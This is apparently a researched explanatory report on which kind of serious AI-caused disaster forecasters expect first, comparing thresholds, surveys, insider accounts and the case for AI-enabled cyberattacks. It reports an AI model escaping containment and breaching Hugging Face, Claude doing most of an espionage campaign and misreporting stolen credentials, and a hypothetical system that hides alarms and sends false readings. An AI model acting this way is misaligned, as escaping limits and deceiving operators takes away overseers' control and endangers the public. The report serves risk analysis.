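# Which Kind of Serious AI-Caused Disaster Is Expected to Come First

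## What would count as a first serious disaster caused by AI

A serious AI-caused disaster is an event with many deaths or very large losses that would not have happened, or not on that scale, without an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers, officials and forecasters who expect such a disaster disagree about the form it will take first. Six candidates come up most often:

- In a cyberattack on infrastructure, people use AI to break into the computers behind power, water, banking, hospitals or communications and put those services out of action.
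- In an accidental failure of software or controls, code that an AI system wrote, or equipment that an AI system runs, goes wrong without anybody wanting it to.
- In a biological attack, somebody makes and releases a dangerous pathogen with an AI system's help.
- In a military accident, AI-guided weapons or AI advice to commanders lead to a strike or an escalation that no government planned.
- In a financial-market failure, automated decisions set off losses that spread faster than people can step in.
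- In a loss of control, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, using software tools) act in ways that people can no longer stop or correct.

Some labels on the list, such as "biological attack", imply an intention, while others, such as "financial-market failure", identify only where the damage occurs. Researchers' schemes for sorting AI incidents are split in the same way, with some classifying why an incident occurred and others what harm it caused (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). One event can therefore fit two labels. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, 2026). This was both a cyber break-in and a case of an AI system acting outside the limits its makers had set.

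Forecasters also differ on what would count. They can make separate choices about how large the event must be, how much the AI must have contributed, and who must agree that it did.

### How large the event must be

The threshold is the number of deaths or amount of damage above which a forecast counts an event as a disaster, but some definitions don't set a number. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, calls an event an AI disaster if it disrupts a community or society and may "test or exceed its capacity to cope". Under that definition, a small town losing its water supply might count as a disaster, while a much costlier loss at a large bank might not.

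Legislators and forecasters usually set numerical thresholds, which vary widely. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the number of people at 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used 50 deaths or $100 billion. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland, whose study Axios reported, used more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a much lower threshold for disruption of a two-hour outage or a loss of $1 million.

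Each pair of numbers implies an exchange rate between lives and money, and that rate affects which kind of disaster comes first. The rules of *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, set the rate at $10 million of damage per death. Dividing the Forecasting Research Institute's two figures gives $2 billion per death, and dividing those of the MIT and Queensland team gives $100,000. With the institute's figures, one crashed airliner would count, while a cyberattack that killed nobody would have to cost $100 billion. With the MIT and Queensland figures, by contrast, a pathogen would have to kill a million people to rank with a $100 billion loss.

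Raising the threshold for a serious disaster can also, by itself, change which kind is expected first. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* describes attacks that cost $10 billion as "qualitatively easier" than attacks that cost $100 billion. Someone could reasonably expect a grid attack to come first if the threshold is $10 billion, but another kind of disaster if it is $100 billion.

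Definitions also differ on what counts as one event. Manifold's question covers a single event and does not allow separate incidents to be added together, while Perset and Aranda allow a "series of events". The difference matters most for war. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) argues that the deaths have begun, because militaries rely on AI software for surveillance and targeting. A reader who counts a whole bombing campaign as one event could conclude that the first disaster has already happened. This is much harder to show if each strike is counted separately, because a particular strike must have killed many people and must not have been going to happen without the software. California's definition excludes lawful federal government activity.

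### How much the AI must have contributed

AI can play a larger or smaller part in causing a disaster. In the weakest case, it is one tool among several, as when a gang tricks an employee with emails that it polished with a chatbot but could have written unaided. In a stronger case, people carry out the act but could not have done it, or not on that scale, without AI. In the strongest case, the AI system itself chooses the steps and carries them out.

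The RAND question required only a weak link to AI. AI had to play a substantial part in the attack, but writing phishing messages was a qualifying use, and a credible report calling the attack "AI-assisted" was enough. Manifold's wording is stricter. The incident must follow directly from the AI's "decisions, actions or output" and must not have been going to happen otherwise. A disaster counts if a person tells the AI to cause one and leaves the planning to it, but not if the person plans it and uses AI only as a research assistant. This excludes the most common picture of a biological attack, in which a human uses AI for advice and does the rest.

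A stricter question, written by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and copied in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires the AI to be the "primary cause", roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault. If an AI system designs a bridge that nobody reviews and the bridge falls, the AI is at fault, but if an engineer who knows that the system makes mistakes approves the design, the engineer is at fault. A company could therefore keep a disaster from counting under Carlini's definition by having an engineer sign off on the design, even if this made the bridge no safer.

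California's law requires different degrees of AI involvement for different kinds of harm. The model must always "materially contribute" to the harm. For a biological or chemical weapon, providing expert-level assistance is enough. For a cyberattack, the model must have acted with no meaningful human oversight, unless it was evading the control of its developer or user. The definition could therefore exclude a city blackout caused by human hackers, even if they needed a model's help at every step.

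The definition at the start of this section takes the middle position, that AI's help must have been necessary for the disaster. Its weakness is that it requires judging what would have happened without AI, and infrastructure fails without AI too. A ransomware gang shut the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line in the eastern United States, for several days in May 2021. If a similar gang used an AI agent to do the same, investigators would have to estimate how far the gang would have got without it.

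A counterfactual test can also include causes far removed from the harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), two scholars of AI policy, described AI that helps a state track its rival's nuclear missiles and submarines. The rival, afraid of losing its weapons, might strike early in a crisis. No AI system need take part in the fighting, but they argued that AI would still have raised the risk of the war. Perset and Aranda's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" could cover this case. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of more than 200 real incidents, required a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, which would exclude it.

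It is also unclear which market losses should count. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasting questions, asked whether to include the loss of about $1 trillion in the value of technology shares after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular. Most question writers exclude such reactions. Manifold's question also excludes a crash that an AI causes if prices soon recover, as they did in the 2010 "flash crash". Under that rule, a financial disaster is very unlikely to come first, even if AI often causes brief crashes.

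Finally, whether a disaster counts depends on what qualifies as AI. In a discussion titled *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, one participant raised MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX that people blame for more than 100 deaths. MCAS was not AI in the usual sense, but a successor with a small machine-learning component would be a borderline case, particularly if the component worked well and the aircraft around it was badly designed. Manifold's question requires a "sufficiently advanced" model, and California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Hoffmann found that harm so far has correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, so a narrow system could cause the first large disaster and not be counted.

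### Who must agree

In May 2023, two users of the forecasting website Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), wrote the question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country...* The G20 is a group of large economies. To count, a disaster had to be "widely attributed" to a cyberattack by AI by the end of 2024. The question resolved No in January 2025, which means that no disaster of this size was widely attributed to such an attack. It would also have resolved No if attackers had caused one but hidden their use of AI.

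The RAND forecasters had a more exact rule for part of this, which required a G20 government, a major cybersecurity or technology company, or a recognised security authority to link the attack to a state. Official attribution takes time, and governments sometimes have reasons to keep quiet. People may agree sooner about a crashed aircraft or a failed control system, because there is wreckage and a known owner. The first AI-caused disaster could therefore be a different event from the first one that people recognise as AI-caused.

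People may be more likely to call a disaster "caused by AI" if an agent visibly did something than if a model gave advice. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which people read about harmful outcomes and assigned responsibility. In the baseline case, where the AI had a medium degree of independence, participants rated the AI above the human on causality, blame and foreseeability. When the researchers split the system into a language model and the agentic tool built around it, participants saw the agentic part as the greater cause.

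### Four ways to the same damage

The six candidates say little about why a disaster happens. Four causes need separate names.

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system's error or by people relying on it wrongly. Misalignment is an AI system competently pursuing aims that its developers and operators did not intend. A structural cause is a condition, such as competition or time pressure, that makes harm more likely without any single culprit.

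Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the structural perspective because they thought that misuse and accident did not cover every cause of harm. They argued that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They drew a parallel with the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables helped cause the war by forcing governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

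An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that a town's water supply fails for ten days during a heatwave and 60 people die.

- Misuse: an extortion gang tells an AI agent to break into the waterworks, and the agent stops the pumps until the town pays.
- Accident: the waterworks lets an AI system run the pumps, a sensor breaks, the system takes an empty reservoir for a full one, and the operator on duty trusts the display.
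- Misalignment: the waterworks has trained its system to keep the number of alarms low, and the system does this by switching alarms off and sending the operators normal-looking readings while the reservoir drains.
- Structural cause: price competition has pushed every waterworks in the region to buy AI scheduling that trims reserves, each system works as sold, and in a drought they all draw on the same reservoir at once.

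The deaths and the loss of water would be the same in each case. Investigators would need the system's logs, and perhaps its training records, to tell whether a broken sensor or hidden alarms caused the disaster.

Real cases rarely fit neatly into one category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, use four similar categories and warn that they overlap and leave gaps. When a self-driving Uber car killed a person in 2018, it looked at first like a simple accident of machine vision. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced that decision to pressure to impress a new chief executive and to look good beside competitors. Negligence is also hard to place in one category. In the argument under *Why I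 hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side held that a negligent disaster is not an accident. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, answered that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. On the definition above, negligent harm is an accident, often with a structural cause.

The threshold also affects how likely AI mistakes are to be the cause. AI failure is the most prominent mechanism of harm in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that Hoffmann analysed. But Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering already prevents most human errors from growing that large. They add that "severe harm" is a very high bar. Both judgements can be right because they concern harms of different sizes, and a disaster that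 kills 60 people falls somewhere between the two.

### First, worst and most worrying

The "biggest" AI danger can mean the disaster most likely to come first, the one that would kill the most people if it happened, or the one with the most expected deaths per year. Suppose that one kind of disaster happens every ten years on average and kills 60 people, while another happens every 200 years on average and kills a million. If the rates stay constant, the smaller kind has about a 95% chance of coming first, but the larger kind causes more than 800 times as many expected deaths per year. Someone can therefore rank the larger kind as the top danger without predicting that it will come first.

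The MIT and Queensland study is mainly about the worst outcomes. In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks by likelihood and severity between 2025 and 2030, but a risk can be rated highly without being the next to occur. The ratings also depend on the scenario, since, according to MIT Sloan, the experts judged each risk once on current trajectories and once with reasonable countermeasures in place.

Worry is an even looser standard. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former American officials described the cyberattacks that trouble them most. One of them, Sulmeyer, now a professor at Georgetown University, feared that somebody would ask an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then knock them offline. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" and put it perhaps one year away, perhaps five. These views are informed, but because the subject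 was cyberattacks from the start, they don't indicate whether a cyberattack will come before a failed control system or a military accident.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute came closer to asking which kind of disaster would come first. It asked forecasters when an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would occur, and it reported the routes to such an event that they most commonly expected. This still differs slightly from asking what comes first, because the most likely route over the decades to 2050 may not be the most likely in the next two years.

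## What forecasters and industry insiders expect to come first

The survey of May and June 2026 was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about the future of AI. The panel consists of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In its first waves it had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in earlier research. The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%.

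Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems ranked next. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, and a biological attack presumably belongs in this group. The institute's summary does not list a financial-market failure or a loss of control, although a break-in at a power company by an escaped AI agent could count as a cyberattack.

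The panel's two leading answers are an AI error in a power grid, which is an accident, and a cyberattack on the grid, which is usually misuse. The panel therefore agrees more about where the damage will occur than about what will cause it.

The ranking reflects how commonly forecasters expected each route, not how much more likely the top routes are than the rest. A route that many people find fairly likely can get more mentions than one that a few people find very likely. The long horizon also matters because most of the probability falls in the 2030s and 2040s, when AI may run far more physical equipment than it does now and so have more chances to cause an infrastructure error. Experts and superforecasters estimated that, if the event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031.

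### How the threshold tilts the ranking

Fifty deaths and $100 billion in damage are very unequal amounts of harm. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, an estimate of what people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Officials use it to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The panel's damage figure is about 140 times as large, equal to roughly 7,000 deaths. Manifold's question uses $10 million per death, which is close to the official value.

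The mismatch favours disasters that kill a few dozen people at once, such as a train collision, a contaminated water supply or a missile that hits the wrong building, over disasters whose harm is mostly financial. A cyberattack that stopped a country's payments for a week and cost $20 billion would do 28 times as much harm as 50 deaths, at the official value of a life, but would not count unless people died. A market failure is even less likely to count because it rarely kills anyone directly, so its absence from the list is weak evidence about whether it would come first under a lower financial threshold.

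The panel's forecasts of cybercrime give an idea of how high the $100 billion threshold is. FBI-reported losses from cyber-enabled crime were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects them to reach $70 billion in 2031, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. A single attack would have to exceed even that yearly total to qualify on damage alone. The comparison is rough, because a long blackout would also cost people who never report a crime. Still, forecasters who named cyberattacks were probably thinking of attacks that kill, for instance by disabling hospitals, or of attacks on a national scale. The high ranking of cyberattacks is more impressive given this threshold.

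Forecasters ranked military systems behind infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, even though one strike can easily kill 50 people. They may have doubted that a strike counted as "AI-driven" if a commander had approved it. If they had counted every deadly strike that AI software helped to plan, they would hardly have put most of the probability after 2031.

Forecasts on Metaculus show how much the probability of a disaster can depend on the size required to count as one. In October 2025, the site gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. For a malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, the forecast was 40%. Both questions cover only malfunctions, so they can't show whether a malfunction would come before a cyberattack.

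Metaculus users expected AI errors to become deadly or very costly sooner than the panel did, and the threshold doesn't explain the difference. Multiplying the median expert's 62% by one in four gives about a 16% chance of an event of the panel's size by 2031. Metaculus users gave a 40% chance to a larger event, from a narrower set of causes, over about the same period. Multiplying medians is only an approximation, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it.

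### Why ratings of danger don't give an order

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the MIT and Queensland study, initially appears to support the prediction that cyberattacks will come first. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only risks within their own expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

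For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years:

- The two lowest levels are "negligible" and "minor".
- "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties, or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million.
- "Severe" harm means up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion.
- "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

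On this scale, the 50 deaths in the LEAP threshold would be "substantial", while the $100 billion loss would be "catastrophic", two levels higher.

The table gives the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity, first on current trajectories and then with new countermeasures. The last column compares the study's categories with the six candidates for the first disaster.

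| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With new measures | Candidates it could include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% | Cyberattack, biological attack, accidental failure, loss of control |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% | Cyberattack, biological attack, military accident |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% | None directly |
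| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% | Any of the six, as a background cause |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% | None directly |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top four means little. The categories also overlap, which is a larger problem. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm, whether with malware, a pathogen or an autonomous weapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI system can do, including hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or a fault. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. "Competitive dynamics" is a structural cause, in which companies or states race one another and release unsafe systems.

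Suppose a company rushes out a model under pressure from rivals, and a gang uses the model's hacking ability to black out a region. That blackout would fit all three categories. Adding the three categories' probabilities gives 59%, but if the experts were mostly imagining events like this one, the chance of at least one happening could be little more than 20%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that catastrophes are probably correlated.

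The experts gave one probability for the whole five years, so their answers would not have shown which disaster they expected first even if each category had been asked about separately. Someone who expects a cyberattack in 2026 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2030. Some of the harm may also have no single date, because experts could apparently count losses that build up from many small incidents. In a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, partly because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

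Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is well suited to coding and most modern infrastructure depends on software. If the experts reasoned the same way, cyberattacks account for much of that category's rating, but the published figures don't separate cyberattacks from biological or autonomous weapons.

The high threshold probably also explains why accidents rank so much lower here than in LEAP. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which covers trusting AI too much, ranked 20th of 24 on severity, but eighth when all the experts, including those from other specialties, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Misplaced trust in software could repeatedly kill dozens of people without ever killing a million. LEAP's threshold was only 50 deaths, and infrastructure errors were among its forecasters' most common answers.

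The two surveys are harder to reconcile on probability. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, while the median expert forecast in LEAP implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of a much less deadly event from any AI cause. Part of the difference may arise because only the Delphi study counts damage to democracy and privacy. The selection of its experts may explain more of the difference. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, who may have no record of accurate forecasting, and they note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. The Delphi study is therefore better evidence of which outcomes specialists consider grave than of how likely those outcomes are.

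Security officials give a similar ranking. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of them current or former government staff. Asked for the three greatest AI threats to US national security, 72% chose misuse by adversaries, with biological and cyber weapons given as examples. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual handing over of human agency to AI tied for third, at 39% each. The top answer again combines biological and cyber threats, which would have to be separated to judge which comes first. Disinformation is a serious threat to a state but is unlikely to kill 50 people in one event. The researchers found respondents through professional networks and showed everyone the options in the same order, which may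 have favored those near the top.

These practitioners took loss of control more seriously than you would expect from LEAP's list. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The two results are compatible because an AI system can escape control without killing anyone or destroying much, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did.

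The three surveys are not fully independent. Two of the four people who wrote the national-security report work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tkeshelashvili is also one of the Delphi study's many co-authors. Where the surveys agree, they may partly reflect one community's shared view of the risks.

### What insiders tell reporters

People inside the AI companies describe a nearer danger. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately planning for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They think the event will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. Many insiders told Axios in October 2026 that they expected "a major event" within six to 12 months, or by October 2027.

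Curi attaches the date only to a major event, without saying how many deaths or how much damage would make it major, so these statements together don't amount to a forecast of a huge cyberattack within a year. An insider who expects a week of failed bank payments and one who expects hundreds of deaths could both agree with Curi's statement. The expected attack could begin either with a person who misuses an available model or with a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's test environment. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment.

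Some of the same companies have given a similar warning in public. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (August 2026) reported an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, which said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets including hospitals and water treatment plants. The letter supports the view that attacks will soon become more frequent and more skilled, but it doesn't show that one of them will be large enough to count as a disaster.

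Yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that its reporters ask almost every AI leader they meet which AI risk worries them most, and nearly all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and other AI leaders had signed a letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons.

Both reports can be accurate because the reporters gathered answers to different questions. An executive can worry most about a pandemic, because it could kill so many people, and still expect a cyberattack to come first. Axios itself wrote that the pathogen "isn't a likely scenario".

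Axios supported the pathogen story with the Delphi study's 12% figures for dangerous capabilities and for weapons. Those figures also cover cyberattacks and other dangers, so they are not estimates of the chance of a pandemic. When the institute asked LEAP's forecasters about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, some expected that smaller "warning events" would come first and make such a catastrophe less likely by leading governments to impose protective rules.

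### How far to trust the insiders

Anonymous interviews have weaknesses as forecasts. Readers can't tell how many people the reporters interviewed, how they were chosen, or how many disagreed. Nobody will be able to score the prediction in October 2027, because "major event" wasn't defined. LEAP asked a large panel about a stated threshold and date, and reported the answers of experts, superforecasters and the public separately.

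Insiders may also have reasons to exaggerate. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) pointed out that talk of AI's power and dangers helps companies raise money, because it implies that few others could develop the technology safely. But several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI, which would give them a reason to play down the dangers. Neither motive clearly explains why insiders would name a cyberattack over some other disaster. However, a company might be more comfortable talking about criminals who misuse AI than about faults in products it sold to hospitals and power companies. That could be one reason why infrastructure errors, which are prominent in LEAP, are missing from the insiders' accounts. Another could be that such errors would happen at the customer's site, where AI developers see less.

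However, insiders know things that survey respondents did not. They work with unreleased models and may hear about failures before the public does. The Delphi study ended in November 2025, LEAP's survey on 10 June 2026 and the national-security survey on 15 July, all before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Reports of other AI systems crossing their limits followed within weeks. The insiders who spoke to Axios in October had had months to absorb this news. They may have learned something real about the hacking ability of AI agents, or they may have given too much weight to a series of vivid incidents.

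Forecasters' past accuracy suggests that the surveys' dates may be too late. In an earlier tournament on long-term risks, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. If LEAP's forecasters have made the same mistake, the first disaster should come sooner than they expect. Faster progress could also change which disaster comes first. It would quickly help a hacker, who needs little more than an AI model and a network connection. An infrastructure error of the kind LEAP's forecasters describe would take longer, because utilities and hospitals must also install AI in their systems. For the next year or two, this difference is a better reason than the anonymous interviews to put a cyberattack slightly ahead of an infrastructure error.

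## The case for a cyberattack on infrastructure

A cyberattack needs no pathogen or other physical material, and its targets already exist in the software that runs power, water, banking and hospitals, much of it old. *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026), a paper from the hedge fund Bridgewater, points to several decades of insecure human-written code, with ownership so scattered that repairing it is a daunting task.

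People who expect a cyberattack to come first also say that AI is very good at programming, and that many criminals and government agencies already break into computers regularly. AI could make these attackers more dangerous without giving them a new kind of weapon. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, told Axios that AI is "scaling existing weaknesses" in insecure software and brittle systems.

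Shared software multiplies the damage, since a flaw in one popular program exposes everyone who runs it. A recent attack in France suggests how this could work with physical equipment. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) reported in October that unknown hackers raised the temperature of refrigerators in hundreds of supermarkets to as much as 50°C, which spoiled food and started fires. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a day. That is far below most of the thresholds for a disaster, and nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI. Landymore thinks they probably did, because so many programmers do, but using it wouldn't show that they needed it.

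### What AI has done so far

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. The group got into only a few of its targets. Claude also reported obtaining login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

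The campaign showed that a model could do most of the work of a break-in, but not that it could shut down a service, which the group apparently wasn't trying to do.

It did weaken an earlier, calmer assessment. In July 2025 about 50 specialists met in Washington for a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). They broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental. Criminals were making plenty of money from stolen passwords and known flaws, so they had little reason to build new tools. That still applies to many criminals, but less to a state or to anyone who wants to cause damage for its own sake.

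Models have since become much better at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. This step used to hold attackers back. In 2025 the leading models were strong at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits, according to Halstead and Righetti (2026) in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Exploit-writing then improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to the same report. SecurityWeek, cited by Landymore, reported that Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities across 1,000 open-source projects, though somebody still has to check which of them are real and serious. Later in the year OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face without anybody directing it to.

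Evidence about criminals is more limited. The security company CrowdStrike counted nearly 90% more AI-enabled attacks than a year earlier, but this count will rise as criminals adopt AI for routine work, even if the attacks do no more harm. CrowdStrike has also reported thefts from South Korean banks, but thieves usually need a bank to keep running, so more theft is only weak evidence that somebody will soon stop a country's payments.

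Access to the strongest models also limits attackers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and ban users, but anybody can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in cybersecurity. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so if the six-to-seven-month gap holds for writing exploits, which is uncertain, downloadable models should have matched Mythos in October or November 2026.

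### From a flaw to a lasting outage

A flaw in a program does no harm by itself. To leave a city without power for a week, attackers would typically have to find a flaw, write an exploit and get into the power company's office network. From there they would have to reach the company's operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. They would then have to work out how that system operates, disrupt enough of it at once to cut the power, and keep the staff from restoring service.

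AI helps most at the beginning of this chain, where the work is reading and writing code and composing convincing messages. It also helps inside an office network, as the 2025 spying campaign showed. How easily an attacker can cross from there into operational technology depends on how well the company has separated the two networks, and some companies have done this badly.

After that, the attackers' advantages shrink. An AI system can read stolen manuals and diagrams quickly, but plants differ, and attackers can rarely rehearse on a copy of the real equipment. Engineers also fit protections that don't rely on the main control computers, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded line and valves that release excess pressure. The argument from shared software is also weaker here, because a regional grid contains equipment of many ages and makes, and a single flaw is unlikely to give attackers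 access to all of it.

Manual work helps defenders most during recovery. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. A water company can run some pumps manually while its customers draw on stored water. To cause an outage lasting weeks, attackers would probably have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers, or attack repeatedly. Former US defence secretary Leon Panetta told Axios that attackers might disable the backup systems too, preventing a timely recovery. Manual operation also requires staff who remember how to do it.

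Payment systems have less physical protection because the service consists mostly of data. Banks can restore their records from backups, but they must first find out which backups are uncorrupted, and a country's shops and employers can't wait long. Cash would help for a few days, at least in places where people still carry it.

Attackers can sometimes interrupt a physical service by attacking only ordinary office software, though usually for days rather than months. In the Colonial Pipeline case of 2021, a gang hit the company's business computers, and the company itself shut down its pipeline as a precaution.

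### What a worm could cost

Malware that spreads by itself avoids much of this difficulty. A worm is a program that moves from computer to computer without its makers having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data as they spread. The two largest examples, both from 2017, were WannaCry, which raised money for North Korea, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

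Both worms used what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", which infects a computer without the user clicking on anything, lets the attacker run any code there with administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and both worms appeared within about two months. Halstead and Righetti treat this as a natural experiment. The attacks followed almost immediately once the hardest component was publicly available, which suggests that a model able to supply it could have the same effect.

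They model the risk by estimating how many people could make a worm, how many of those would release it, and how much damage it would do. The table gives their survey respondents' rough counts of possible attackers and the report's view of what would motivate them.

| Possible attacker | Rough number | Willingness to release a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | Some would, for politics, to show off or to do damage |
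| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | Similar, despite the risk of prosecution |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 100–1,000 | Past worms had limited aims, but terrorists might go further |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | Possible for money or during a conflict |
| The most capable states | About 5 | Unlikely outside a conflict, partly because worms can spread back home |

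A modest gain in capability could matter so much because many people are already near the top level of skill. If AI enabled a quarter of the 10,000 individual professionals in the low estimate to develop an elite exploit, and only one in 1,000 of those 2,500 were willing to build and release a worm, there would be two or three attackers. The one in 1,000 is invented, but history suggests that the real share isn't zero. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers repeatedly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers, sometimes apparently just to prove that they could.

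GovAI worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the pilot survey. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts completed the first wave, but only four of the experts returned for the second. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which a study had found "Elite Exploit Uplift". This meant that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. Respondents assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

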